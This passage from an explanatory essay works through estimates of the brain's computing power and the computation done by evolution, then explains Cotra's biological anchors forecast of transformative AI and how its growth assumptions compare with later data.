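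The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and on average a spike reaches each one between 0.1 and 1 times a second. In the simplest model, the spike adds a fixed amount, positive or negative, to the voltage of the receiving neuron. That is one addition, or one FLOP. As a higher figure, Carlsmith allows 100 FLOP. This leaves room for the way a spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, which costs 40 FLOP on one published estimate, and for things he might have missed. The two ends of his range are then:

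- 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s
- 10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

These firing rates are lower than the 100 spikes a second used in several older estimates. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the brain couldn't supply the energy for all of them to do it. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons in the cortex averaged 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. If Lennie was wrong and the true average is 10 spikes a second, the top of Carlsmith's range rises to 10^18.

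A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. Synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, but a simulation may have to update every neuron each millisecond, even when no spike arrives. Simple leaky neurons like the one in the earlier worked example need about 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s each, or roughly 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain, which is within the range. If the simulation also had to update every synapse each millisecond, it would make 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, and that figure would have to be multiplied by the FLOP per update.

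### What each level of detail costs

If more of the biology matters, matching the brain takes more computing power. Signals that arrive together on the same part of a dendrite, one of the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals, can have more effect than the same number spread out. To capture this, modellers divide each neuron into many compartments with separate voltages. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that this takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as the Hodgkin-Huxley model, the standard equations for a nerve impulse, which treat the neuron as a single compartment. The usual figures for simulating the chemistry inside cells come from a 2008 study of brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom.

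| What the simulation includes | Where the figure comes from | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Each spike at a synapse, as one addition | 10^13–10^15 spikes per second × 1 FLOP | 10^13–10^15 |
| Each spike at a synapse, with its effect over time | 10^13–10^15 spikes per second × 100 FLOP | 10^15–10^17 |
| The voltage and ion currents of each neuron | 10^11 neurons × 1.2 million FLOP/s | 10^17 |
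| The same for every part of the dendrites | 10^11 neurons × 10^9–10^10 FLOP/s | 10^20–10^21 |
| The chemicals involved in metabolism | Sandberg and Bostrom's rough estimate | 10^25 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | Sandberg and Bostrom's rough estimate | 10^43 |

Readers can use the table to convert a view about how brains work into a number. For example, Milinkovic and Aru's claim that no level of the brain runs independently of the others would imply a figure closer to those in the lower rows. An informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation put the necessary detail somewhere between spiking neurons, at 10^18 FLOP/s, and metabolism, at 10^25. The attendees were not a random sample of neuroscientists. Carlsmith warns that the experts he spoke to weren't either, and that they may have leaned towards low figures.

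Researchers haven't settled how much computation dendrites add. Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) predicted the voltage of one kind of cortical neuron with over 90 percent accuracy by adding up its inputs and applying a single nonlinear step. David Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) used a seven-layer network to imitate another kind to the millisecond. Both groups imitated detailed computer models of neurons, which may be wrong. Nobody knows how much accuracy a working brain needs.

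### A limit from physics and a comparison of wiring

Carlsmith's third method gives an upper bound instead of an estimate. Landauer's principle in physics sets the least energy that a computer must use to erase one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature, E is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If a computer needs no more than one FLOP for each bit a brain erases, then 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough to match it, whatever its dendrites are doing.

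If this bound holds, the bottom two rows of the table include a huge amount of activity that makes no difference to what a person can do. Carlsmith thinks the bound probably holds but that the argument for it isn't conclusive. The argument would fail if the brain used some physical process that uses little energy but takes a great many FLOP to simulate.

The fourth method compares how quickly brains and computers move information around. The research group AI Impacts estimated that signals in a brain cross between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 connections per second. The few computers it examined performed about 600 FLOP for every connection they could cross in a standard test. The same ratio would give a brain about 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith hadn't checked this estimate. The estimate's weakness is that the ratio reflects how engineers designed those computers, and brains may be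 quite different.

Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, and gave a probability below 10 percent that it takes more than 10^21. The minimum could be much lower. He compared his task to working out how many bricks a bridge needs by counting the bricks in an old one. That many will do, but a better design might use far fewer.

### Comparing brains with current machines

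A rate of 10^15 FLOP/s is no longer unusual. When Carlsmith wrote, a $10,000 chip could do about 10^14, and Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, could do 4 × 10^17. Nvidia's H100 chip, which came out in 2022, does about 10^15 with 16-bit numbers, which seem to be more precise than synapses. If each chip takes 2 kilowatts, including cooling, the 946-megawatt data centre Colossus 2 could run about 470,000 of them. Together they would do nearly 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, about half the rate that Carlsmith was more than 90 percent sure would be enough.

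A single H100 couldn't run a model of a brain, however, because it has only 80 gigabytes of memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, which would fill the memory of 1,250 of these chips. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a brain simulation whose synaptic strengths would have filled 10,000 terabytes. He couldn't store them, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

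A fast enough machine also needs a program. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that needed about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train. So even if 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to run a human-level program, developers may need an enormous amount of computation to produce one.

### The cost of replaying evolution

Natural selection is the only search known to have produced human intelligence from scratch, so its cost is a natural figure to estimate. To replay it on a computer, programmers would have to test each simulated animal, which means running its brain. Shulman and Bostrom therefore counted neurons:

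1. About 10^19 insects are alive today. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, they have 10^24 neurons in all.
2. Other animals might raise this to 10^25. People hardly matter to the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10^7 of them, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.
3. A very simple model of a neuron costs about 1,000 FLOP/s, so running all these neurons at normal speed takes 10^28 FLOP/s.
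4. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must run a billion times faster, at 10^37 FLOP/s.

The published estimates range from 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, depending on the model of the neuron. The top of the range fits the inputs used, since the most detailed model needs about 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, but the bottom doesn't seem to. The least demanding models, which treat groups of neurons as units, need a hundred to a thousand times less computation than the simple one, or 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron. That gives 10^34 or 10^35 FLOP/s. To reach 10^31, the computer could perform only one operation per neuron for every 17 minutes of the animal's life.

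Over the year-long replay, these rates add up to about 3 × 10^44 FLOP with simple neurons, and from 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP with the others.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated all the computing that nervous systems have done since the first neurons. This estimate, the evolution anchor, is one of six in her biological anchors method of forecasting AI. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft review from 2023, list her inputs:

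- The first neurons appeared about a billion years ago, or 10^16 seconds.
- About 10^21 animals were alive at any one time.
- The average animal's nervous system performed about 10^4 FLOP/s, roughly as much as a nematode worm's.

Multiplying these gives the anchor:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

A billion years is closer to 3 × 10^16 seconds, so the product is closer to 3 × 10^41, but a factor of three hardly matters here. The figure of 10^4 FLOP/s for a worm is plausible. *C. elegans* has about 7,000 connections between its neurons, which would perform about 7,000 FLOP/s if each passed on one signal a second and each signal took one FLOP.

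Cotra's total is about a thousand times lower than Shulman and Bostrom's, although their 10^37 looks smaller than her 10^41 because the two figures are in different units. The difference comes in roughly equal parts from the number of neurons and the computation per neuron. If her animals have 302 neurons each, as *C. elegans* does, her estimate implies about 3 × 10^23 neurons alive at a time, some 30 times fewer than Shulman and Bostrom assume, and about 33 FLOP/s per neuron instead of their 1,000.

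The figure of 10^41 FLOP is a best guess at how much computing evolution did, but forecasters use it as a soft upper bound on how much developers will need. If the methods people design are at least as efficient as natural selection, developers shouldn't need more computing than evolution used. The bound could be too low if evolution succeeded here only after failing on many other planets, for which Ege Erdil, a forecaster, allows up to six orders of magnitude. It could also be far too high, because Shulman and Bostrom think that engineers' shortcuts might save 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude.

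### Where the replay begins

Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, argues that most of the computing behind human intelligence happened during evolution rather than during a person's lifetime, because evolution lasted about a billion times as long. The gap is much wider when measured in operations instead of years, because so many animals were alive at once. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s completes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP by the age of 18, and Cotra's total for evolution is more than 10^17 times that.

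The total also depends on where the replay starts. Starting with something like simple chemistry would require very few assumptions, but would use most of the computing on uninteresting behaviour. Starting later would take less computing, but programmers would have to decide which features of living things to build in, and could leave out something essential. Hannun thinks the best compromise may be to start with a digital equivalent of the first large multicellular organisms.

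Cotra's estimate, like Shulman and Bostrom's, starts at about the time nerve cells first evolved, which makes the total much smaller. About 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells are alive today, and at one FLOP/s each they would need 500,000 times as much computing as all the animals in Cotra's estimate. Leaving them out seems reasonable, because engineers already have electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry of cells.

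### The cost of an environment

Animals evolved in the real world, which nobody had to compute. In 2022 the forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that replaying evolution on a computer would also require simulating the animals' world, so Cotra's anchor might be too low to serve as an upper bound. As examples of the computing power that simulated worlds need, he gave a computer suitable for the game Minecraft, which can do about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and one that researchers used to simulate the Earth's atmosphere, which could do about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

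Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running these computers for a billion years would take 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP respectively, which are negligible beside 10^41. But this provides only one copy of Minecraft for the whole planet. If each of Cotra's 10^21 animals needed the smaller of those amounts for its surroundings, the environment would take 50 million times as much computing as the nervous systems, and the total would be around 10^49 FLOP.

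Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on Sempere's post that the environment might not need to be elaborate. A replay could consist of fairly simple games that the AI plays for a very long time, and the games might then take no larger a share of the computing than in other kinds of training. Another commenter calculated that adding 40 percent to Cotra's estimate would provide almost 10^12 FLOP/s for every ten-metre square of the Earth's surface, which is more than Minecraft needs. Sempere answered that things move from one square to the next, so the squares would be awkward to simulate separately.

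Shulman and Bostrom had already argued that the best environment for evolving intelligence is probably not a close copy of nature. One designed to reward abstract reasoning could need less computing and work better. This seems right, but nobody has evolved human-level intelligence in such an environment, so we don't know how much computing it would take.

A blogger known as Meandering Moose took the opposite view and proposed simulating everything down to the molecules. The calculation starts with 10^10 people of 10^28 atoms each, and multiplies by a million to include other living things and their surroundings. Simulating all these atoms for 10^16 seconds, at one FLOP per atom per second, would take 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think one FLOP is far too little for an atom that interacts with others, and that the factor of a million is arbitrary.

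The compute needed to simulate evolution depends on the simplest environment in which intelligence would evolve. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to estimate this and made little progress. For now, 10^41 FLOP is an upper bound only for people who already believe that intelligence would evolve in an environment that takes little compute to simulate.

### Energy from the Sun

Erdil took another approach and asked how much computing the Earth's energy could have paid for. The Earth receives about 4 × 10^24 joules from the Sun each year and radiates it back into space, which is at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. At that temperature, Landauer's principle allows about 10^47 bit erasures a year. Erdil then reduced this figure in four steps:

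- by 2 to 3 orders of magnitude, because each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures
- by 4 to 5, because real systems are much less efficient than the limit
- by 2 to 3, because most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution
- by 2, because the Earth's surface is at about 300 degrees above absolute zero, not 3

He arrived at 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. His reductions, taken at their extremes, would give 10^43 to 10^46. He started from a firm physical limit, but most of the reductions are guesses, so the result is a cautious estimate of the most evolution could have done, not a strict bound. It also leaves Sempere's objection unanswered, because simulating a natural process can take more energy than the process itself.

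Ahuja and Schmidt replaced Landauer's limit with the efficiency of a human body or brain, assuming that most living things process information less efficiently than people do. They got 2 × 10^40 FLOP using the body and 6 × 10^40 using the brain, and offered the lower figure as an upper bound.

The upper bound is oddly a fifth of Cotra's best guess, though a factor of five means little when some inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The bound also depends on how much of the Sun's energy one counts. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, a billion years of sunlight converted at the same rate would give about 2 × 10^47 FLOP. A total near 10^40 therefore makes sense only if less than a millionth of that energy counts, and it is an upper bound only if that share is a generous estimate.

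### Counting the chemistry of all life

The largest recent count comes from Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*. They define a "bio-op" as a small molecular change with a biological function, such as making or breaking a chemical bond. Photosynthesis captures about 10^14 to 10^15 watts, and a bond takes between a few hundredths of an electronvolt and a few electronvolts (an electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^−19 joules). From these figures, they estimate that life performs 10^33 to 10^35 bio-ops a second, and has performed 10^50 to 10^52 in four billion years. They were trying to check figures from Philip Kurian, whose published range runs from about ten orders of magnitude below theirs to eight or more above.

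These are best guesses about chemistry, and they can't be compared directly with FLOP. Most of the events are the ordinary upkeep of cells, including those of plants and microbes. The totals also depend heavily on what is counted as one event. Lloyd and Reilly get 10^19 bio-ops a second for the brain by counting each molecule that carries a signal across a synapse. Counting each signal as one event instead gives 10^15 from the same inputs, because about 10,000 molecules carry each signal.

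They also compare life's 10^50 bio-ops with the 10^14 to 10^15 bits of text used to train language models, and suggest that it may be too soon to expect AI to be as efficient and sophisticated as natural intelligence. This argument is weak because it compares chemical events with stored data. The bio-ops in a leaf, for example, contribute nothing that a developer would need to reproduce.

| Estimate | What it counts | Total | Best guess or upper bound |
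|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Solar energy converted at the efficiency of a human body | 2 × 10^40 FLOP | Upper bound on evolution's computing, if the share of energy is generous |
| Cotra | Nervous systems over a billion years | 10^41 FLOP | Best guess about evolution; soft upper bound on what developers need |
| Shulman and Bostrom | The same, with more neurons and a simple model of each | 3 × 10^44 FLOP | Rough estimate, with the number of neurons set high |
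| Erdil | Computing that the Earth's energy could support | 10^45 FLOP | Cautious estimate of the most evolution could have done |
| Meandering Moose | Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10^60 FLOP | Intended as an upper bound, though the cost per atom is probably too low |
| Lloyd and Reilly | Chemical events in all living things | 10^50–10^52 bio-ops | Best guess, but not in FLOP |

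No existing computer comes close to any of these totals. Lloyd and Reilly estimate that all the world's digital processors together perform about 10^21 operations a second. At that rate, Cotra's 10^41 FLOP would take about three trillion years.

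## Turning biological quantities into dates

The wait would be three trillion years if the world's computers never improved. If their combined speed grew tenfold every year, they could do all 10^41 FLOP within a single year about 13 years from now. If it only doubled every year, that would take about 42 years. Forecasting a date from a biological quantity therefore also requires an estimate of how fast computing power will grow.

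*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) combined the two in the best-known forecast of this kind. "TAI" means transformative AI, or AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's. This isn't quite the same as human-level AI, since a system that automated scientific research might transform the world while remaining worse than people at many other things.

### How the method works

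Cotra replaced the question of when TAI will arrive with two that are easier to put numbers on: how much computation it would take to train such a system, and when somebody could afford that much. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate R, the computation that training would take with the algorithms of 2020. R is a probability distribution, because nobody knows the true figure.
2. For each later year, estimate S, the most that anyone would spend on one training run, and D, the number of FLOP that a dollar buys.
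3. Estimate A, the factor by which better algorithms have cut the requirement since 2020. Multiplying S, D and A gives the effective compute available that year.
4. Read off how much of the distribution for R lies at or below that amount.

In symbols:

P(someone can afford the training run by a given year) = P(R ≤ S × D × A)

For example, if effective compute reaches 10^34 FLOP in some year and 40 percent of the distribution lies below 10^34, the probability for that year is 40 percent.

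Being able to afford a training run doesn't guarantee that it will work. Holden Karnofsky points out in *Forecasting transformative AI* that developers also have to find a way for the AI to practise a task like scientific research a huge number of times, which could be prohibitively difficult. But someone might find a cheaper method that needs a smaller training run. Cotra guessed that the reasons for delay and the reasons for an earlier date would roughly cancel out.

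### From a brain to a training run

Three of Cotra's six anchors start from the computing speed of a brain and assume that TAI will be a neural network much like those of 2020. The cost of training it is then:

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the computation the network does for each second of experience. A second of experience is the amount of material a person takes in during one second. N is the number of examples the network needs. H, which Cotra calls the effective horizon, is the number of seconds of experience in each example, or roughly how long the network must act before it gets useful feedback.

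Cotra set F at 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she guessed that 2020 network designs were somewhat less efficient than evolution's. She estimated N from the number of weights. Typical networks do between 1 and 100 FLOP per weight each time they run, and a network that keeps up with human speech and reactions has to run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. She settled on about 30 FLOP per weight per second, which implies 3 × 10^14 weights, about as many as the brain has synapses. Experiments with smaller networks suggested that N grows roughly as the number of weights to the power 0.8, which gives about 10^13 examples.

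With a horizon of one second, the cost is then 10^16 × 1 × 10^13, or 10^29 FLOP. A horizon ten times as long costs ten times as much. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, and she split it into three ranges:

- Short: 1 second to about 17 minutes. A network learning to handle customer service calls gets most of its feedback this quickly, since it can learn by predicting the next thing a human agent would say.
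- Medium: 17 minutes to 12 days.
- Long: 12 days to 32 years. A network might need horizons like these to acquire abilities that natural selection could only judge over a lifetime, such as learning new skills quickly.

On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of these ranges are about 30 seconds, 9 hours and a year, which give 3 × 10^30, 3 × 10^33 and 3 × 10^36 FLOP. Cotra's medians are somewhat higher, probably because she multiplied whole distributions rather than just their midpoints.

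A long task doesn't necessarily need a long horizon. Karnofsky gives the example of an AI that practises adding one good sentence to a half-finished essay. If it learns to do this well, it may be able to write a whole essay by repeating the step, without practising on whole essays. How far the hardest human tasks break down this way matters a great deal, because a network that learns in one-minute pieces takes about half a million times less computation to train than one that needs a year for each example.

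### A lifetime, a genome and all of evolution

The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while a person grows up. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds (about 32 years) performs 10^24 FLOP. That is only about ten times as much as DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Cotra multiplied this estimate by 1,000 because neural networks need far more practice than people. GPT-3 trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of play.

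Even so, Cotra found the lifetime anchor hard to believe. If so little computation were enough, some company with a few hundred million dollars would probably have trained such a system already. She therefore ruled out amounts below the 10^23 FLOP that AlphaStar used and lowered the probability of amounts up to 10^27 FLOP. This removed about 30 percent of the anchor's probability.

The genome anchor is based on the observation that evolution searched through genomes, which are small, rather than through all possible brains. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so Cotra set the number of weights at 7.5 × 10^8 and left F unchanged. She chose a horizon averaging about five years, in line with the time between generations. By the same rule as before, N is about 3 × 10^8, and training would take roughly 5 × 10^32 FLOP.

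She objects to this one because the mouse genome is about the same size as ours. If genome size determined the cost, training a mouse-sized network to learn new video games quickly should have cost only about $2 million in 2020, but nobody had managed it, despite various attempts.

The evolution anchor, 10^41 FLOP, is the right requirement only if engineers' methods are no more efficient than natural selection. Cotra thought engineers' methods were probably much more efficient. By her figures, training AlphaStar took less computation than the world's nervous systems perform in one second, and one second of evolution should have produced nothing cleverer than the first jellyfish-like animals. The comparison is slightly too favorable to AlphaStar, since a jellyfish has to do more than play one game, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters.

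The table gives Cotra's weights, which are her probabilities that each anchor is the right guide to the cheapest training run that would work. The rounded medians come from CeSIA's *Forecasting*, part of a textbook by the French Centre for AI Safety. (That account swaps two of the weights, giving 15 percent to the short horizon and 20 percent to the long one.)

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median training FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Cotra's weight |
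|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, with an allowance for less efficient learning | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many weights as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after hours or days | 10^34 | 30% |
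| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after months or years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

In the last case, Cotra assumed that TAI would not arrive this century. She thought someone could reasonably give this case a 25 percent probability, but she couldn't see how to defend 50 percent.

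### Spending, hardware and algorithms

The rest of the forecast concerns what people will be able to afford. Cotra assumed that the cost of the largest training run would rise from about $1 million to $1 billion by 2025, then double about every two years until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy. The computation a dollar buys would double every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. Progress in hardware and algorithms would slow as each approached a ceiling.

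To see what these assumptions imply, suppose that TAI needs 10^35 FLOP, which is 12 orders of magnitude more than the largest training runs of 2020. If algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, the gains add up like this, in orders of magnitude:

| Period | Spending | Hardware | Algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2025 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| 2025 to 2042, when spending reaches its limit | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.6 |
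| 2042 to 2047 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The total passes 12 in about 2046. Cotra's actual median was a few years later, partly because progress in her model slows before reaching a ceiling and partly because of the 10 percent chance that no anchor is high enough. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, the combined forecast reaches 50 percent in about 2052. The evolution anchor alone doesn't reach 50 percent until about 2090, and then it stays near that level.

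It stays there because Cotra capped the gains from both hardware and algorithms. In 2100, 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP would be about $2 trillion, which would buy 2 × 10^36 FLOP at her hardware limit of 10^24 FLOP per dollar. She allowed algorithms to add at most five orders of magnitude, bringing the total to the equivalent of 2 × 10^41 FLOP, just above the middle of the distribution for evolution. By then, only economic growth would still be raising the total, at 3 percent a year.

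### How the forecast has held up

*Biological Anchors*, a 2022 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the report's probabilities as 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Other summaries put the median at 2053 or 2055. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* records that Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in August 2022. Two years earlier she had considered 2040 the earliest median anyone could plausibly defend.

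Later versions gave earlier dates too. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model in which AI speeds up research on AI, and its median was 2043. In 2025 John Crox replaced Davidson's inputs with values measured by Epoch AI, and the model gave 2030. Alexander reviewed this history in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) and concluded that Cotra's median was about twenty years too late, mainly because she had underestimated progress in algorithms.

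Strictly speaking, nobody can score the median yet. TAI hasn't arrived, and Alexander was comparing an old forecast with newer ones, which could also be wrong. But the inputs for 2020 to 2025 are open to checking. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Crox's figure, from Epoch AI's data, is 10.7-fold, of which more and better hardware supplied 3.6 and better algorithms the other 3.0. (The two 3.6s are a coincidence.)

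In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the contestants' median forecast in 2022 was that the most expensive training run by 2024 would cost $35 million. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion by 2025 was a much better guide to spending than the contestants' figure.

Cotra expected algorithms to improve about 1.3-fold a year, but the measured rate was 3.0-fold. This difference accounts for roughly three quarters of the error in the growth rate, measured in orders of magnitude. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that by 2019 developers could match a 2012 image-recognition network with 44 times less computation, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. She chose a lower rate, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on a narrow test they can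 work on directly than on something as broad as TAI.

Alexander argues that the opposite happened. By 2019, matching a 2012 network was easy and few improvements were left to find, while many remained at the frontier. However, her adjustment from 1.7 to 1.3 accounts for only about a third of the error on algorithms. The rest was already in the image-recognition data she used.

Cotra had acknowledged that she spent the least time on this part. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* noted in 2022 that she put most of her effort into the distribution for R, which spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little into the growth trends. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety research group Apollo Research argued that Cotra should have used distributions instead of single values for the growth of algorithms and hardware, and that the single values made her model too confident.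 The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates that Alexander now considers typical.

The newer figures for algorithms are also uncertain. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement per year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses different evidence, comparing how two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, improve with more training, and estimates about 3.5-fold per year. The agreement is encouraging, but neither estimate was measured on TAI, and the speed of progress varies a lot from task to task.

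### What a growth rate does to the date

If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, the wait is simple to calculate:

years = (orders of magnitude to go) / log₁₀ g

At 3.6-fold growth, each order of magnitude takes about 1.8 years, and at 10.7-fold it takes slightly less than one. From about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3, the waits are:

| Requirement with 2020 algorithms | Distance from GPT-3 | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
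|---|---|---|---|
| 10^35 FLOP, between the medium and long horizons | 12 orders of magnitude | 22 years | 12 years |
| 10^41 FLOP, the evolution anchor | 18 orders of magnitude | 32 years | 17 years |

At the faster rate, even a developer who had to match all the computing of evolution would do so in about 2037, sooner than one who needed a millionth as much but progressed at the slower rate. Combining Ho's range for algorithmic progress with the measured growth in hardware and spending gives a wait of 9 to 15 years to gain 12 orders of magnitude.

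The assumption of constant growth probably won't hold for 17 years, because much of the recent growth came from spending, which can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. If the cost of the largest run doubled every year from $1 billion in 2025, it would pass 1 percent of American GDP in a little over eight years. *AI and Compute*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly found that the cost of continuing an earlier trend would become unsustainable before the end of the decade, even if a dollar bought twice as much computation every two years.

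Physical constraints may limit training compute first. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP will probably be possible by 2030, limited first by electricity and then by chip manufacturing capacity. If algorithms also improve threefold a year from 2020 to 2030, they would multiply effective compute by about 59,000, bringing it to about 10^34 FLOP in 2030, which is also the median for the medium horizon. Going much further would require new power plants and many more chip factories.

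If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year until 2030 and doubles every year after that, the 12-order requirement moves from about 2032 to 2036, and the 18-order requirement moves from 2037 to 2056. A slowdown delays forecasts that rely on the evolution anchor the most, because nearly half of the 18 orders still remain in 2030.

### Nostalgebraist's objection

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model rests almost entirely on the assumption that Moore's law will continue. Moore's law originally described the growing number of transistors on a chip, but here it means the steady fall in the price of computing. If computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper, any finite requirement eventually becomes affordable, even one as absurd as simulating hundreds of millions of years of animal life. On this view, the biological anchors hardly affect the forecast.

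Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth first. If hardware does get cheaper, the model calculates when the requirement becomes affordable, which is more than restating the assumption. He also thinks that TAI is now on course to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, in which case the objection would not matter.

The first reply is fair, although a meteor is a poor comparison because engineers have serious reasons to expect prices to fall more slowly. The second depends on how fast algorithms improve. In the 12-order example, if hardware had stopped improving in 2020, the date would move from about 2046 to about 2070 under Cotra's assumptions about spending and algorithms, so nostalgebraist was largely right about Cotra's model as she built it. If algorithms improve threefold a year instead, the date is about 2033 with continued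 hardware improvement and 2035 or 2036 without it.

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* also supports Alexander. It reports that spending on computing for machine learning had grown much faster than Moore's law over the previous decade, so cheaper hardware was not the main cause of the growth.

The forecast still relies on bold assumptions. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year for thirteen years, they would end up more than a million times as efficient, which is more than the highest limit Cotra set. Anyone who doubts that algorithms can improve that much should expect a later date. Nostalgebraist had also complained, almost as an aside, that Cotra based the forecast for algorithms on a single paper about image classifiers.

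### How much the biology contributed

Alexander reports that if you remove every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, the model's dates barely change. In the table, the weighted average of the six anchors' median exponents is about 34.4, while the medium horizon alone gives 34. At 3.6-fold growth, that difference changes the date by about eight months. Dropping only the evolution anchor has a somewhat larger effect. It lowers the average to 33.6, which changes the date by about a year and a half.

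The estimate from the brain matters a lot, and the other anchors drop out because they lie on both sides of it. A network that does ten times as much computation per second also has about ten times as many weights, so it needs about six times as many examples, and training it takes about 60 times as much computation. Carlsmith's main range for the brain runs from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The training computation differs by about seven orders of magnitude between the two ends, which shifts the date by 13 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 7 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's error about the growth rate shifted the date by about ten years in the 12-order example.

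Later forecasters can also check the anchors against what has happened since. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, it is now a little above 10^29 FLOP. That is above the median for the lifetime anchor, but nothing on the scale of the industrial revolution has resulted. This is some evidence against the anchor, though about half of its probability was on larger amounts of compute.

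Alexander thinks that recent history has ruled out the short horizon too, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds. This seems premature. Effective compute is still nearly three orders of magnitude below the median for that anchor, and even at the faster rate it won't reach it until about 2029. He also seems to treat the horizon as the length of the tasks a system can do, like METR's time horizon, whereas Cotra defines it as the amount of experience in each training example. A model trained mostly to predict the next word that can now work for hours would count in favor of the short horizon.

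Without biology, a forecaster could still have plotted the growth of computing, but would have had no particular reason to choose 10^35 FLOP over 10^25 or 10^60 as the amount needed to match natural intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, thinks that brains and evolution are no guide to that amount, while Karnofsky thinks the biological anchors are useful for bounding the date but not for pinpointing it. They disagree about whether engineers' methods resemble natural selection closely enough to estimate the computation engineers will need from the computation evolution used.

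## How technological progress differs from natural selection

Natural selection and engineering both improve designs by trying variants and keeping the better ones. They have little else in common, and Yudkowsky and others conclude that evolution is a poor guide to technology. If they are right, evolution's slowness is no reason to expect AI late, but its success is also less of a reason to expect AI soon. Some of the differences favour engineers, and others favour evolution.

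### Foresight, targets and copying

Selection favours a mutation only if it helps the animals that carry it now, not because it could make a later improvement possible, so evolution rarely undoes an old layout. The nerve that connects a giraffe's brain to its voice box runs down the neck, loops round an artery near the heart and comes back up, a detour of several metres. This route was short in the giraffe's fishlike ancestors, and evolution has kept it in the giraffe, whereas an engineer would reroute the nerve directly.

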